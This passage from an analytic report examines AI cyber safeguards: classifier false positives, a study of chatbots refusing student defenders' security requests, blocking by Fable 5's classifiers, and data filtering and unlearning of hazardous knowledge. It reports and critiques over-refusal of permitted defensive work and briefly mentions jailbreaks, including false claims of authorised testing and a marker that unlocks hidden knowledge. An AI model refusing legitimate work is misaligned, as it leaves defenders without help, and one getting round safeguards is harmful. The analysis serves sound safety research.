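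It could instead send the flagged documents to a slower and more careful model. If that model had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, 11,500 documents would remain flagged, about 78 per cent of them hazardous. Missed hazardous documents would rise from 500 to 975. The two models would probably share many mistakes, because attack detail can lead both to flag a harmless report.

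The average error rate can also hide where the mistakes fall. Suppose that 20,000 of the harmless documents are threat intelligence reports and the classifier flags 60 per cent of them, producing 12,000 false positives. If it flagged about 3.9 per cent of the other harmless documents, its overall false-positive rate would still be a respectable 5 per cent, even though the developer would lose most of its threat intelligence.

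The same problem affects figures for deployed models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. Most people don't use a chatbot for security work, so the safeguards could have triggered in a much larger share of a malware analyst's sessions.

### Removing whole documents

A hazardous report may have only a few dangerous sentences. Suppose that every document in the example has 400 sentences, and that 12 of the sentences in each hazardous document are actionable. Removing the 59,000 flagged documents would delete 23.6 million sentences, and fewer than one in 200 of them would be actionable.

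Filtering by sentence doesn't automatically solve this, because a sentence classifier with the same error rates, run on the whole collection, would wrongly remove 5 per cent of almost 400 million harmless sentences. The developer would do much better to run the document classifier first and then search only the flagged documents for actionable sentences.

| Method | Actionable sentences removed, of 120,000 | Harmless sentences removed |
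|---|---|---|
| Remove every flagged document | 114,000 | 23.5 million |
| Check every sentence in the collection | 114,000 | 20.0 million |
| Check only the sentences in flagged documents | 108,300 | 1.2 million |

Checking only the flagged documents saves about 95 per cent of the harmless text that whole-document removal would delete, but misses 5,700 more actionable sentences. The real saving would be smaller, because harmless sentences in an attack report are harder to recognise than sentences chosen at random. These numbers are invented, but Rathi and Radford found a similar effect with medical text in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. For the same loss of medical ability, removing individual word fragments did less damage to related knowledge than removing whole documents.

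Cutting sentences can also make the remaining text harder to understand. A detection rule makes little sense if the filter has removed the request it is meant to catch. If the filter removed only the exploit request from the invented passage, a model could still learn the order of the attack's steps from the other sentences. That order may be the most useful part for a beginner who can download a public exploit but doesn't know what to do with it.

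## How often models refuse or block defensive security work

Anthropic's list describes what its cyber classifiers should block, but both classifiers and models trained to decline dangerous requests make mistakes, so either can block or refuse a defender's request. The most detailed measurements cover models from 2024 that declined requests themselves. The evidence on the classifiers of 2026 is mostly company statements and complaints from security researchers.

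### 2,390 requests from a student competition

At the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues at the company Scale AI analysed 2,390 conversations from the event, each with one request and one answer. All the requests came from defenders, so the researchers counted every refusal as a mistake.

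Most safety benchmarks test only whether a model helps with something harmful, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Campbell and colleagues mention a few exceptions. In security, CyberSecEval 2 measures false refusals, but on synthetic tasks in the style of hacking contests. The competition data come from people who needed an answer while somebody was breaking into their systems.

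Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 per cent of requests, GPT-4o 10.2 per cent and Llama 3.3 6.6 per cent. Together they refused 291 times in 2,390 answers, or 12.2 per cent. Given that total, the three models evidently did not each answer every prompt, so some of the difference in their refusal rates may come from different requests.

The refusal rate also varied by task, from zero for log analysis to 43.8 per cent for hardening, which means changing a system's settings to make it harder to break into. The rate was 34.3 per cent for malware analysis, 22.7 per cent for vulnerability assessment and 18.9 per cent for incident response. The paper does not give the number of requests in each category, so some of these rates may be based on very few. For example, seven refusals out of 16 requests would give 43.8 per cent.

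Campbell and colleagues then looked for 11 words associated with attacks, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell", and for phrases suggesting that the student had permission, such as "blue team" or "authorized". The approximate prompt counts in the table come from the published rates. For example, if a share *x* of the prompts contained an attack word, then 30.5*x* + 11.2(1 − *x*) = 12.2, so *x* is about 5 per cent.

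| Prompts | Refused | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| With an attack word | 30.5% | 120 |
| Without an attack word | 11.2% | 2,270 |
| With a sign of authorisation | 21.8% | 100 to 140 |
| Without a sign of authorisation | 11.6% | 2,250 to 2,290 |
| With both | 50.0% | 10 |

Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap for attack words. The 50 per cent figure is much less reliable. It comes from about five refusals in ten prompts, so the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 20 to 80 per cent.

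### How the researchers counted refusals

A program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a typical refusal phrase, such as "I'm unable to" or a reference to ethical guidelines. It also counted any answer containing "potentially malicious" or "could be used for". A helpful analysis of a suspicious file might easily include either phrase, so the refusal rate for malware analysis is especially doubtful.

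Three of the authors checked 200 answers by hand. The program had flagged 50 per cent of them as refusals, but the authors counted only 35 per cent. The two agreed on 80 per cent of the answers, so by the authors' judgement 65 of the 100 flagged answers were refusals, as were 5 of the 100 unflagged ones.

The overall refusal rate that Campbell and colleagues report may be about right, even though the program mislabelled many individual answers. They conclude that their rates are upper bounds, but that doesn't follow, because the sample can't be typical of the whole set, in which the program flagged only 12.2 per cent of answers. If the program's error rates for flagged and unflagged answers were the same throughout, about 189 of the 291 flagged answers were real refusals, and it missed about 105 more among the other 2,099. That makes 294 refusals, or 12.3 per cent. The comparisons between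 groups are less reliable, because the mistakes may be more common in some kinds of answer than in others.

### Different prompts are hard to compare

The abstract compares prompts containing attack words with "semantically equivalent neutral requests", but nobody wrote matching pairs of prompts. Students who used the word "exploit" were probably asking for different things from those who did not, and some of their requests may have been riskier.

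To test the effect of claiming authorisation, the researchers also had a language model remove the claim from refused prompts. The refusal rate for the group fell from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent, a difference of about ten answers. This is better evidence than a comparison of different prompts, but the paper describes rewriting only the prompts that a model had refused, so the rate could not rise. Some of the fall may be chance, because models often answer the same question differently on a second attempt. A fair test would also rewrite the prompts that the models had answered, and resend the originals unchanged.

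The one example in the paper also makes it doubtful that every prompt in the collection was defensive. A student wanted a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, for a competition try-out. Llama refused, but it complied when the rewritten prompt mentioned a "cybersecurity challenge" and improving the group's skills, which still gives the request a legitimate purpose. The tool is for attacking, even if the student meant it for training.

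Campbell and colleagues suggest that a claim of permission may draw a model's attention to the risk, or resemble a jailbreak. The second explanation has some basis, since the group that used Claude for espionage in 2025 also claimed to be doing authorised tests. Any attacker can type such a claim, so a model has little reason to trust it. But the claim is a reason to refuse more often only if, among people asking for the same thing, attackers make it more often than defenders. Student defenders in a competition have good reason to say they have permission.

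### Why keywords barely predict a refusal

The researchers trained several classifiers to predict which prompts the models would refuse. They scored each classifier by AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen refused prompt above a randomly chosen answered one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1.

| Information given to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Embedding of the prompt | 0.827 |
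| Which model answered | 0.623 |
| Attack words and signs of authorisation | 0.572 |
| Task category | 0.569 |

Lee and colleagues found that sentence embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, predicted refusals well. Attack words hardly helped predict refusals, even though the models refused prompts containing those words nearly three times as often as prompts without them.

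The two results are compatible because the words were rare. About 36 of the 291 refusals came on prompts with an attack word, and the other 255 came on prompts without one. The words therefore appeared in 12.4 per cent of refused prompts and 3.9 per cent of answered ones. A classifier that knew only whether a word was present would have an AUC of

½ + (0.124 − 0.039) / 2 ≈ 0.54

because it could not rank the 95 per cent of prompts that had none of the words. An embedding differs for every prompt. It can place a question about how malware survives a restart close to a request to write such malware, even if neither contains a listed word.

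Campbell and colleagues infer that the models refuse requests whose meaning is close to harmful content. This is plausible, but they did not measure how close the students' prompts were to harmful ones, and they acknowledge that they don't yet know what the boundary represents. An embedding also reflects other features of a prompt, such as its style or whether it asks for a script. If several teams asked nearly the same question, the classifier may also have done well partly by recognising near copies.

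The models often answered prompts similar to the ones they refused. For each prompt, the researchers found the ten others with the most similar embeddings. The models had refused 32.7 per cent of these when the original prompt was refused, and 12.3 per cent when it was answered. A defender could often have got an answer by rewording a refused prompt, but rewording takes time during an attack, and an automated agent may not try it.

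The researchers planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but the paper reports no result, so the effect of refusals on defence remains unknown. All three models date from 2024, so the rates reflect safety training at that time and don't measure how often current models refuse.

### Fable 5's wide safety margin

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a much wider safety margin than its earlier models, so that the classifiers would miss fewer harmful requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that a wide margin limits the damage from a weak jailbreak, because a user who gets slightly past the boundary will usually get an answer only to a harmless request that the classifier had blocked as a precaution. Anthropic accepted the extra false positives in order to offer the model's other abilities to everyone.

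Tests before launch suggest the safeguards made misuse harder. According to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, Anthropic's automated attackers succeeded in 5.4 per cent of attempts against Fable 5 and 56.6 per cent against the older Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic described them as unrepresentative of real use. Within a few hours, the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that worked for single questions about finding and exploiting flaws, but it did not complete a long attack in the time it had. None of these tests compared a wide margin with a narrow one, so they don't show how much of the protection came from blocking harmless requests.

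Security researchers noticed the blocking immediately. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force team, wrote on X that Fable 5 refused anything "tangentially cyber related", including "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post", according to SC Media. Matt Suiche, another security veteran, told TechCrunch that even asking for secure code triggered the safeguards. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that the system had sent his routine incident response, detection and forensic work to Opus 4.8.

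Anthropic's July 2026 list counts all of these tasks as benign, so by that standard the blocks were errors. Palmiotti's example is also credible, since the classifiers check what the model reads as well as what the user types. But none of the three said how many attempts they made or how often they were blocked, and people are more likely to post about a blocked request than a successful one.

A small test suggests that Palmiotti's "any" was an overstatement. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an undated and anonymous web page, reports the results of giving the model 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic benchmark. It found that the classifiers blocked none of the 15 questions on computer security but all 15 on school biology, including one about giraffes and natural selection. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Fifteen questions are too few to rule out a block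 rate of up to about 20 per cent, and multiple-choice questions are nothing like an analyst's work.

### A narrower jailbreak and a stricter classifier

Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer restrictions. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

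Anthropic found in its own tests that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By Anthropic's account, part of the added burden on defenders came from blocking something that attackers could already do with other tools.

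Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse its controls, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. Alex Stamos, who organised the letter, feared a precedent under which American models "can't do defensive security research". The letter was about the government's controls, so it is not evidence that all the signatories opposed Anthropic's safety margin.

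Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, opposed both. In her company's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she points out that coding and debugging are "the daily work of defense". She argues that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, while attackers can use foreign or open-weight models. She compares the new classifier to the American export controls of the 1990s, which led software makers to ship weak encryption that criminals could break. She would keep some safeguards and remove those most likely to obstruct defenders.

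Her argument is strongest for tasks that many models can do, because blocking them in one model delays defenders but hinders attackers little. It is weaker for abilities that only Fable and Mythos have. SC Media reports that in June Anthropic expected other companies to release comparable models with fewer protections within six to twelve months, between December 2026 and June 2027. If they do, blocking even these abilities will hinder attackers less.

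The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that without Fable's overcautious classifiers, users would have had to use Opus for every request, not just the roughly 5 per cent that fall back to it, because an unrestricted Fable was never an option. This is a good answer to the complaint that Fable left defenders worse off than in May, but not to Moussouris's worry that defenders will fall behind attackers, who may get better models in the meantime.

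### What a block costs

An analyst who wants a summary of a report may hardly notice when the request falls back to Opus 4.8, but the difference can be large for harder work. CyberScoop's *Anthropic’s new model is Mythos on a leash* describes tests of exploit writing in which Opus 4.8 averaged 5 out of 16 and an early version of Mythos averaged nearly 10.

Opus 4.8 also has safeguards. CyberScoop reports that it could reproduce nearly 80 per cent of known flaws in a set of open-source projects without them, but only 1 per cent with them. A defender trying to confirm that a flaw is real may therefore lose Fable's help and then get none from Opus.

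A single block can also affect the rest of the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the app stays on Opus until the user switches back, and the original request may then trigger another block because it is still in the conversation. Customers who connect their own software to the model have to set up the fallback themselves, or they get no answer. One false positive could therefore stop an automated overnight investigation of an intrusion until somebody notices.

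### Block rates since the launch

Anthropic's launch figure of fewer than 5 per cent of sessions includes correct blocks, as The Hacker News (2026) points out, so it is only an upper limit on the overall disruption, not a false-positive rate. It also covers other subjects, such as biology.

On 1 September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with adjusted safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see about 60 per cent fewer cyber interventions per session, and that medical and biology questions would trigger 85 per cent fewer. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

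How much a 60 per cent cut helps depends on the starting rate. If Fable 5 interrupted an analyst's work in half of all sessions, the cut would still leave interruptions in one session out of five. Pogorelec reported a similar reduction for Fable 5.2 in early testing. If that reduction came on top of the first and applied to the same analyst, about 8 per cent of sessions would still have an interruption. Anthropic's announcements of these reductions don't include a rate for people who do security work.

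Anthropic's less prominent statements suggest that the rate stayed high for some time. The company wrote that Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but that its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. On its help page for both Fable models, Anthropic warns people doing routine security tasks to expect "high fallback rates". It also says it charges for some blocked requests involving biology, attempts to copy a model, and advanced AI development because its false-positive rates are lowest in those areas. Cybersecurity has the only other classifier, so Anthropic in effect confirmed that this classifier had a higher false-positive rate than the others as of September.

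Opus 5 and 5.5 are less restrictive. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* states that they may hand requests for exploits, penetration testing and searches for flaws in compiled programs to another model, while users can still scan source code and sort security problems by urgency. Anthropic also considers how far it trusts an account, so two people could send the same request and get different results.

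Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, still has cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic describes as strong in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The trend since July has been towards fewer blocks, but it is unclear how much of a problem remains for defenders.

### Testing models on real reports

Neither the competition study nor the multiple-choice test was designed to test how a model responds when an analyst gives it a threat intelligence report. A study of this could start with about 200 published documents, including vendor reports, advisories with and without attackers' commands, ATT&CK pages and emulation plans. The testers would ask the model to do the same few tasks with each document, such as summarising it for a board, listing the indicators and writing a detection rule.

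To find out which part of a document causes a block, researchers would repeat the requests with the commands removed, with only the indicators left, and with an unrelated document of the same length. Comparing versions of the same report would avoid the main weakness of the competition study, in which the prompts with attack words may have asked for different things than the prompts without them. Researchers would also send each request several times, each time in a fresh conversation, because a single answer may be a fluke.

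Counting blocks and refusals would be easier than it was for Campbell and colleagues, because Fable's API identifies the classifier that blocked a request, and Anthropic distinguishes these blocks from refusals by the model itself. Security staff would still have to read a sample of the answers, since a vague summary can be as useless as a refusal. They should also compare the fallback model's answers with Fable's on requests that aren't blocked, to estimate how much a block reduces the quality of the answer.

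With 200 documents, a measured block rate of 10 per cent would be accurate to within about 4 percentage points. The testers should also include some plainly harmful requests, such as rebuilding the malware described in a report, because otherwise a model with no safeguards would get the best score.

The result would help developers decide what to fix. If Fable blocked the board summary only when the commands were present, the classifier would be reacting to the document rather than the analyst's request. Anthropic could give more weight to what the user wants done with a file. Until it did, analysts could remove the commands before uploading a report, but they would need those commands to write the detection rule.

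## Experiments on removing hazardous knowledge from models

Blocking requests leaves a model's knowledge intact, so several research groups have tried to change what the model knows. Most of them worked on biology or medicine and only a few on hacking, so their results apply to threat intelligence mostly by analogy.

### Dropping whole documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, varying which documents they left out of the training data. They wanted to remove biological knowledge that might help someone build a weapon. As a stand-in for that knowledge, they used the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that is close to dangerous but harmless in itself.

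Their filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the target subjects. About 92 per cent of the pretraining documents passed this stage. A small classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents, can then screen the documents with two or more listed terms to determine which to drop. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training.

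In the two filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues describe in most detail, the blocklist was the only filter in the main phase of training, where it removed 8.42 per cent of documents. Only one of the two models used the classifier, in a shorter final phase. There the blocklist would have removed 9.36 per cent of documents, but the classifier cleared nearly half of those, so even in biology the keyword list flagged about twice as many documents as the classifier judged necessary to remove.

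The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to rate each answer to a hazardous question without seeing the alternatives. On ordinary multiple choice, they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than chance. Part of that advantage over chance may be test-taking skill, since always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the original biology questions. The researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology.

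The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this, whereas the safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics. Further training on harmless Wikipedia text was enough to weaken it, but did not restore the filtered models' knowledge.

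O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a high barrier, because anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run more. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two processors. They expect good training text to be the main constraint, and note that the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to make.

Other measurements of relearning are much less encouraging. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model, described earlier, needed only about 100,000 tokens to predict biomedical text as well as an unfiltered one. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford found that a model with whole documents filtered out needed only 1.5 times as much text to recover as one treated with a leading unlearning method. Both experiments measured how well a model predicts medical text in general, while O'Brien and colleagues tested models on particular hazards. A model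 can probably relearn a field's vocabulary and style long before it recovers specific facts, so filtering may protect the facts for longer.

Filtering gives no protection when someone supplies the missing text. The filtered models did well on questions about a biology paper when its abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering protected against more kinds of attack than either method did alone. But none of the models withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied text.

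### Removing word fragments

To keep the harmless paragraphs in a flagged document, Rathi and Radford had a classifier label every token. It used the words on both sides of each token, because a word such as "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. The researchers tried two ways of handling the flagged tokens. In loss masking, the tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In removal, the model isn't trained to predict them either, and a placeholder replaces them in the input.

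The experiments used medicine as the knowledge to remove and biology as the related knowledge to keep, in models ranging from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For the largest model, removing tokens caused a compute slowdown of more than 7,000 times on medical text, compared with about 30 times for dropping whole documents. A developer using unfiltered text could therefore match the token-filtered model's ability to predict medical text with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing. The slowdown increased with model size.

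The gap between 7,000 and 30 overstates the practical difference, because even a modest improvement in predictions takes an enormous increase in computing. On two sets of medical exam questions, both kinds of filtering brought the model close to chance. Token filtering lowered scores more than the other kind on one of those sets and on a set of general medical questions, and it slightly reduced knowledge of biology. The ignorance was clearer on open questions, where one filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

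Token removal was also harder to undo. The largest model trained with it needed about 13 times as much medical text to recover as the unlearned model did, compared with three times for loss masking. A model therefore seems to learn a good deal from hazardous text it reads, even when it isn't trained to predict that text.

The method depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some labels, even a small rise in errors made the filter much less effective. A stricter threshold could compensate in larger models, but it removed more useful text and reduced overall performance.

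### What carries over to security

Neither experiment had to separate attack from defence. O'Brien and colleagues accepted the WMDP questions as their definition of hazardous and did not address the grey areas. Rathi and Radford removed the whole of medicine. The equivalent in security would be to remove everything about intrusions, including the knowledge defenders want, and keep the rest of computer science. Rathi and Radford write that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information, though they consider it safer than the alternatives available after pretraining.

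A security blocklist built in the same way would work poorly on threat intelligence, because it would surely include terms such as "payload" and "backdoor", and nearly any intrusion report contains at least two such terms. Filtering by token would at least preserve the paragraphs on victims and motives.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. A model can't work out from general reading which mutations appeared in a particular flu experiment. But a model that codes well enough can find a flaw in a program by reading it, and developers won't remove code from the training data.

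Threat intelligence reports are full of precise facts, such as which group uses which malware and what its files look like. No experiment has tested this directly, but if the suspicion is right, filtering these reports would effectively remove the details that help a defender recognise a group while doing little to remove a model's ability to find and exploit flaws.

The protection would also be easier to defeat in a security model. An attacker who wanted to retrain a biology model would need expensive, specialised text, whereas ATT&CK, government advisories and large archives of vendor reports are free to download, so a small group could assemble a training set in days. However, the filtered biology models could still answer questions about abstracts they were given, which suggests that a filtered security model could still summarise a report that an analyst pastes in. But those questions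 were easy for a layperson who had the abstract. Connecting a report with odd entries in a company's logs takes background knowledge that the model might no longer have.

### Unlearning the WMDP cyber questions

Researchers can test unlearning on security without paying for pretraining. They usually measure it with WMDP's 1,987 cyber questions, a count given in *ICCU* (2026). *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) describes the questions as drawn from security concepts and from passages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The questions cover vulnerabilities and exploitation more than the habits of particular attacker groups.

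Recent methods do well on this test. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports that a small open model's accuracy fell from 43.1 to 26.5 per cent (guessing would score 25). Its score on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, fell by less than one point. The method redirects the model's internal activity while it runs and leaves its weights alone, so anyone with the weights could leave the redirection out. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) also reports hazardous-knowledge scores close to chance, with a smaller drop in MMLU scores than more aggressive methods cause.

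A score near chance is not necessarily good news, because many of the questions are harmless. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), the researchers checked 128 of the cyber questions by hand and judged that 20 tested nothing dangerous. One asks which command changes a file's permissions, and another what to use to compress a file. A model that forgot only the dangerous material would still answer the harmless questions as well as before. For their own model, which started at 58 per cent, the target would therefore be

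(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128 ≈ 0.30

or 30 per cent. The same calculation for the model that started at 43.1 per cent gives about 28 per cent, and more if it knew the easy questions better than the hard ones. Its final score of 26.5 per cent is slightly lower. The difference is too small to prove anything, but it may mean that the method suppressed some ordinary computing knowledge along with the rest.

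Cruder methods of removing hazardous knowledge also damage useful knowledge. According to *AGT^AO* (2026), one existing method cut a model's computer science score from about 50 to 15 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The paper's own method kept it at 51. Its example of dangerous knowledge is, surprisingly, that a Windows password of more than 15 characters stops the system from creating an old, weak type of password hash. This could help an intruder understand why a hash is missing, but an administrator could also use it to protect every account in a company.

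Unlearning may also fail to remove the knowledge. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) concludes that no current method reliably erases it, and that nobody can yet certify that a deployed model has lost the knowledge rather than suppressed it. The survey calls for tests against attackers who have the weights and know which method the developer used. Multiple-choice scores, which most of these papers rely on, can't replace such tests.

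### Marking hazardous sentences

In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee and colleagues instead keep the hazardous text and label it with the sentence markers described earlier. They call this method Token Inoculation.

The model first trains on the marked text. In the main biology experiment, a marker came before about 40 per cent of the sentences in the hazardous documents. The model then trains on 2,000 hazardous questions whose answers follow the marker, and on 500 of the same questions without the marker, which it should refuse. About 7,000 ordinary questions and conversations help keep it useful. When the model is in use, the company running it doesn't insert the marker, so hazardous questions should get a refusal.

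For a model with 14 billion parameters, Lee and colleagues compared the results with the original model, an unlearning method called RMU, and ordinary training to refuse:

| Model | Hazardous biology questions answered correctly | MMLU average |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 1.9% | 47.9% |

The MMLU average covers biology, virology and subjects outside science. Token Inoculation kept 93 per cent of the original score, while ordinary refusal training kept 60 per cent. Token Inoculation's advantage over RMU in this table is small, because RMU was already at the level of guessing and a score below that level mostly reflects refusals.

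The difference was clearer when the models had to write their own answers. The RMU model rarely refused and usually answered incorrectly, but a wrong answer can still contain usable detail. At least one of three AI judges found actionable information in 45 per cent of the original model's answers, 13.8 per cent of the RMU model's and 6.9 per cent of the Token Inoculation model's. The model given ordinary refusal training had the lowest rate, 3.5 per cent, but it also refused 48.2 per cent of the harmless virology questions. The Token Inoculation model refused 30.1 per cent of them, which is still a high rate for people who study viruses.

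The MMLU average understates this loss. In a test that simulated a deployed chatbot, Token Inoculation's accuracy on ordinary biology fell from 89.6 to 66.4 per cent, and it refused one biology question in five. Its accuracy outside science rose from 79.4 to 89.2 per cent. Better answers on law or history don't help a biologist whose questions are refused, and they wouldn't help an analyst whose model had lost its knowledge of malware.

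The hazardous knowledge remains in the model. When the researchers supplied the marker at the start of the answer, the model got 80.4 per cent of the hazardous questions right. Typing the marker into a question didn't help a user, because the model then refused slightly more often. But the method assumes the company keeps the weights private, and Lee and colleagues state it isn't designed to stop someone who has them.

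### The cybersecurity trial

For security, Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure on the same 14-billion-parameter model. The additional reading came to 20,294 documents:

- 849 documents with marked hazardous sentences;
- 4,173 other security documents, mostly harmless;
- 15,272 general articles from Wikipedia.

The question set also needed 2,000 refusals, compared with 500 in biology, and nearly 3,000 harmless security questions to stop the model from refusing too much. Half of those harmless questions were specifically about defence.

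They report the results only as plots. At every level of accuracy on hazardous questions that Token Inoculation reached, it kept more knowledge of computer security, college computer science and subjects outside science than the methods they compared it with, including RMU and ordinary refusal training. Without printed scores, readers can't tell how many harmless security questions the model stopped answering, which a defender would need to know.

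The trial used WMDP material rather than vendor reports. The researchers had filtered its harmless questions to exclude anything offensive, so they were easier to separate from the hazardous ones than an analyst's questions would be. A better test would be a request to explain how a group stole passwords so that an analyst can write a detection rule.

### Does a model need to know what it refuses?

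Lee and colleagues argue that a model refuses more precisely when it has more knowledge of the hazardous subject. If so, filtering threat intelligence could make over-refusal worse, because a model trained without text about intrusions would have trouble telling a defender's question from an attacker's.

To test the idea, they varied the share of the 2,000 marked answers that were correct, from 30 to 100 per cent in five steps, and trained five models at each step. They dropped one of the 25 for refusing too little or too much, which left 24. For each, they measured how many hazardous questions it answered correctly when the marker was present, and how selective its refusals were without it. Selectivity is

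1 − (refusal rate on harmless questions / refusal rate on hazardous questions)

so it is 1 if the model refuses only hazardous questions and 0 if it refuses both kinds equally often.

Models that kept more hazardous knowledge were more selective, with a Spearman correlation of 0.54 (1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly). With 24 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. A second experiment, with 15 models that wrote longer answers, gave 0.68.

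The correlation is worth taking seriously, but it is weaker evidence of cause than one would expect from a randomised experiment. Lee and colleagues assigned the share of correct answers at random, but they calculated the 0.54 from the knowledge each model ended up with. A model whose training went well might score highly on both measures. In the second experiment they also reported the correlation with the assigned share, which was lower, at 0.52, and only just statistically significant.

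More importantly, every model had already been trained on the same hazardous documents before the experiment began. Wrong answers in the later training may have taught some of them to answer badly after the marker without removing the knowledge. The experiment therefore doesn't compare a model trained on the hazardous text with one that wasn't, which is the comparison a developer needs when deciding whether to filter pretraining data.

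Rathi and Radford came closer to making that comparison, and their result at first seems to contradict Lee and colleagues. They trained filtered and unfiltered models to refuse medical questions. The model that had never seen the medical tokens refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained with whole documents removed from its data refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones.

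Rathi and Radford's models had to refuse an entire subject, which a model can do by recognising that the material is unfamiliar. Lee and colleagues instead wanted to separate hazardous biology from ordinary virology, which belong to the same subject. The filtered medical models struggled with a task of that kind because they couldn't reliably distinguish neurology from infectious disease. Security also requires distinctions within a subject, so Lee and colleagues' result is probably more relevant, though the evidence for it is thinner.

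### Leaving out practice instead of text

Anthropic has tried to limit its models' hacking ability in training, but has published little about how. When it announced Claude Opus 4.7, it did not describe the method or effect of its experiments on reducing that ability. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi judged the model better than Opus 4.6 in general but similar in cybersecurity. That would be consistent with a partly successful attempt, though abilities also improve unevenly when nobody tries to limit them.

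Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, states that the company did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had also withheld such training from Opus 4.8.

Leaving security tasks out of the training that follows pretraining is different from filtering the pretraining data. In this later training, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Without security tasks, the model gets no deliberate practice at breaking into systems, but its pretraining data may still include thousands of accounts of how people do it. The model also practises programming, and debugging a program is good preparation for finding its flaws. Filtering would remove the accounts but not the programming practice.

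Anthropic compared Opus 5 with its predecessor and with Mythos 5, with safeguards switched off:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Full exploits on those targets | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Full exploits of Firefox, in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Full exploits of Chrome's JavaScript engine | 2 | 99 | 132 |
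| Multi-stage attack scenarios completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them. From about 830 starting points, Opus 5 produced four exploits and Mythos 5 produced 13. Those counts would be thin evidence alone, but the Firefox results show the same gap with far more successes. The comparison can't establish that a model picks up flaw-finding from general skill but needs practice to write exploits, because Anthropic's account of Opus 5 doesn't describe how the training of Mythos 5 differed, and the models may differ in many other ways.

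Neither Opus 5 nor Opus 4.8 had deliberate cyber training, yet Opus 5 found flaws in twice as many targets and wrote six times as many Firefox exploits. Anthropic likewise attributed Claude Sonnet 5's hacking skill to its general abilities. General progress therefore brings a good deal of offensive skill, and presumably would even if a developer filtered out threat intelligence.

The gap also disappeared in the tests that most resemble the intrusions in threat intelligence reports. The UK AI Security Institute put an early version of Opus 5 into simulated networks with outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, and found it about as capable as Mythos 5. Opus 5 took over one company network from start to finish in 8 of 10 attempts. The networks were small and undefended, so this doesn't show that the model could take over a well-defended company. But leaving out cyber tasks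 evidently didn't stop it from learning to move through a weak network.

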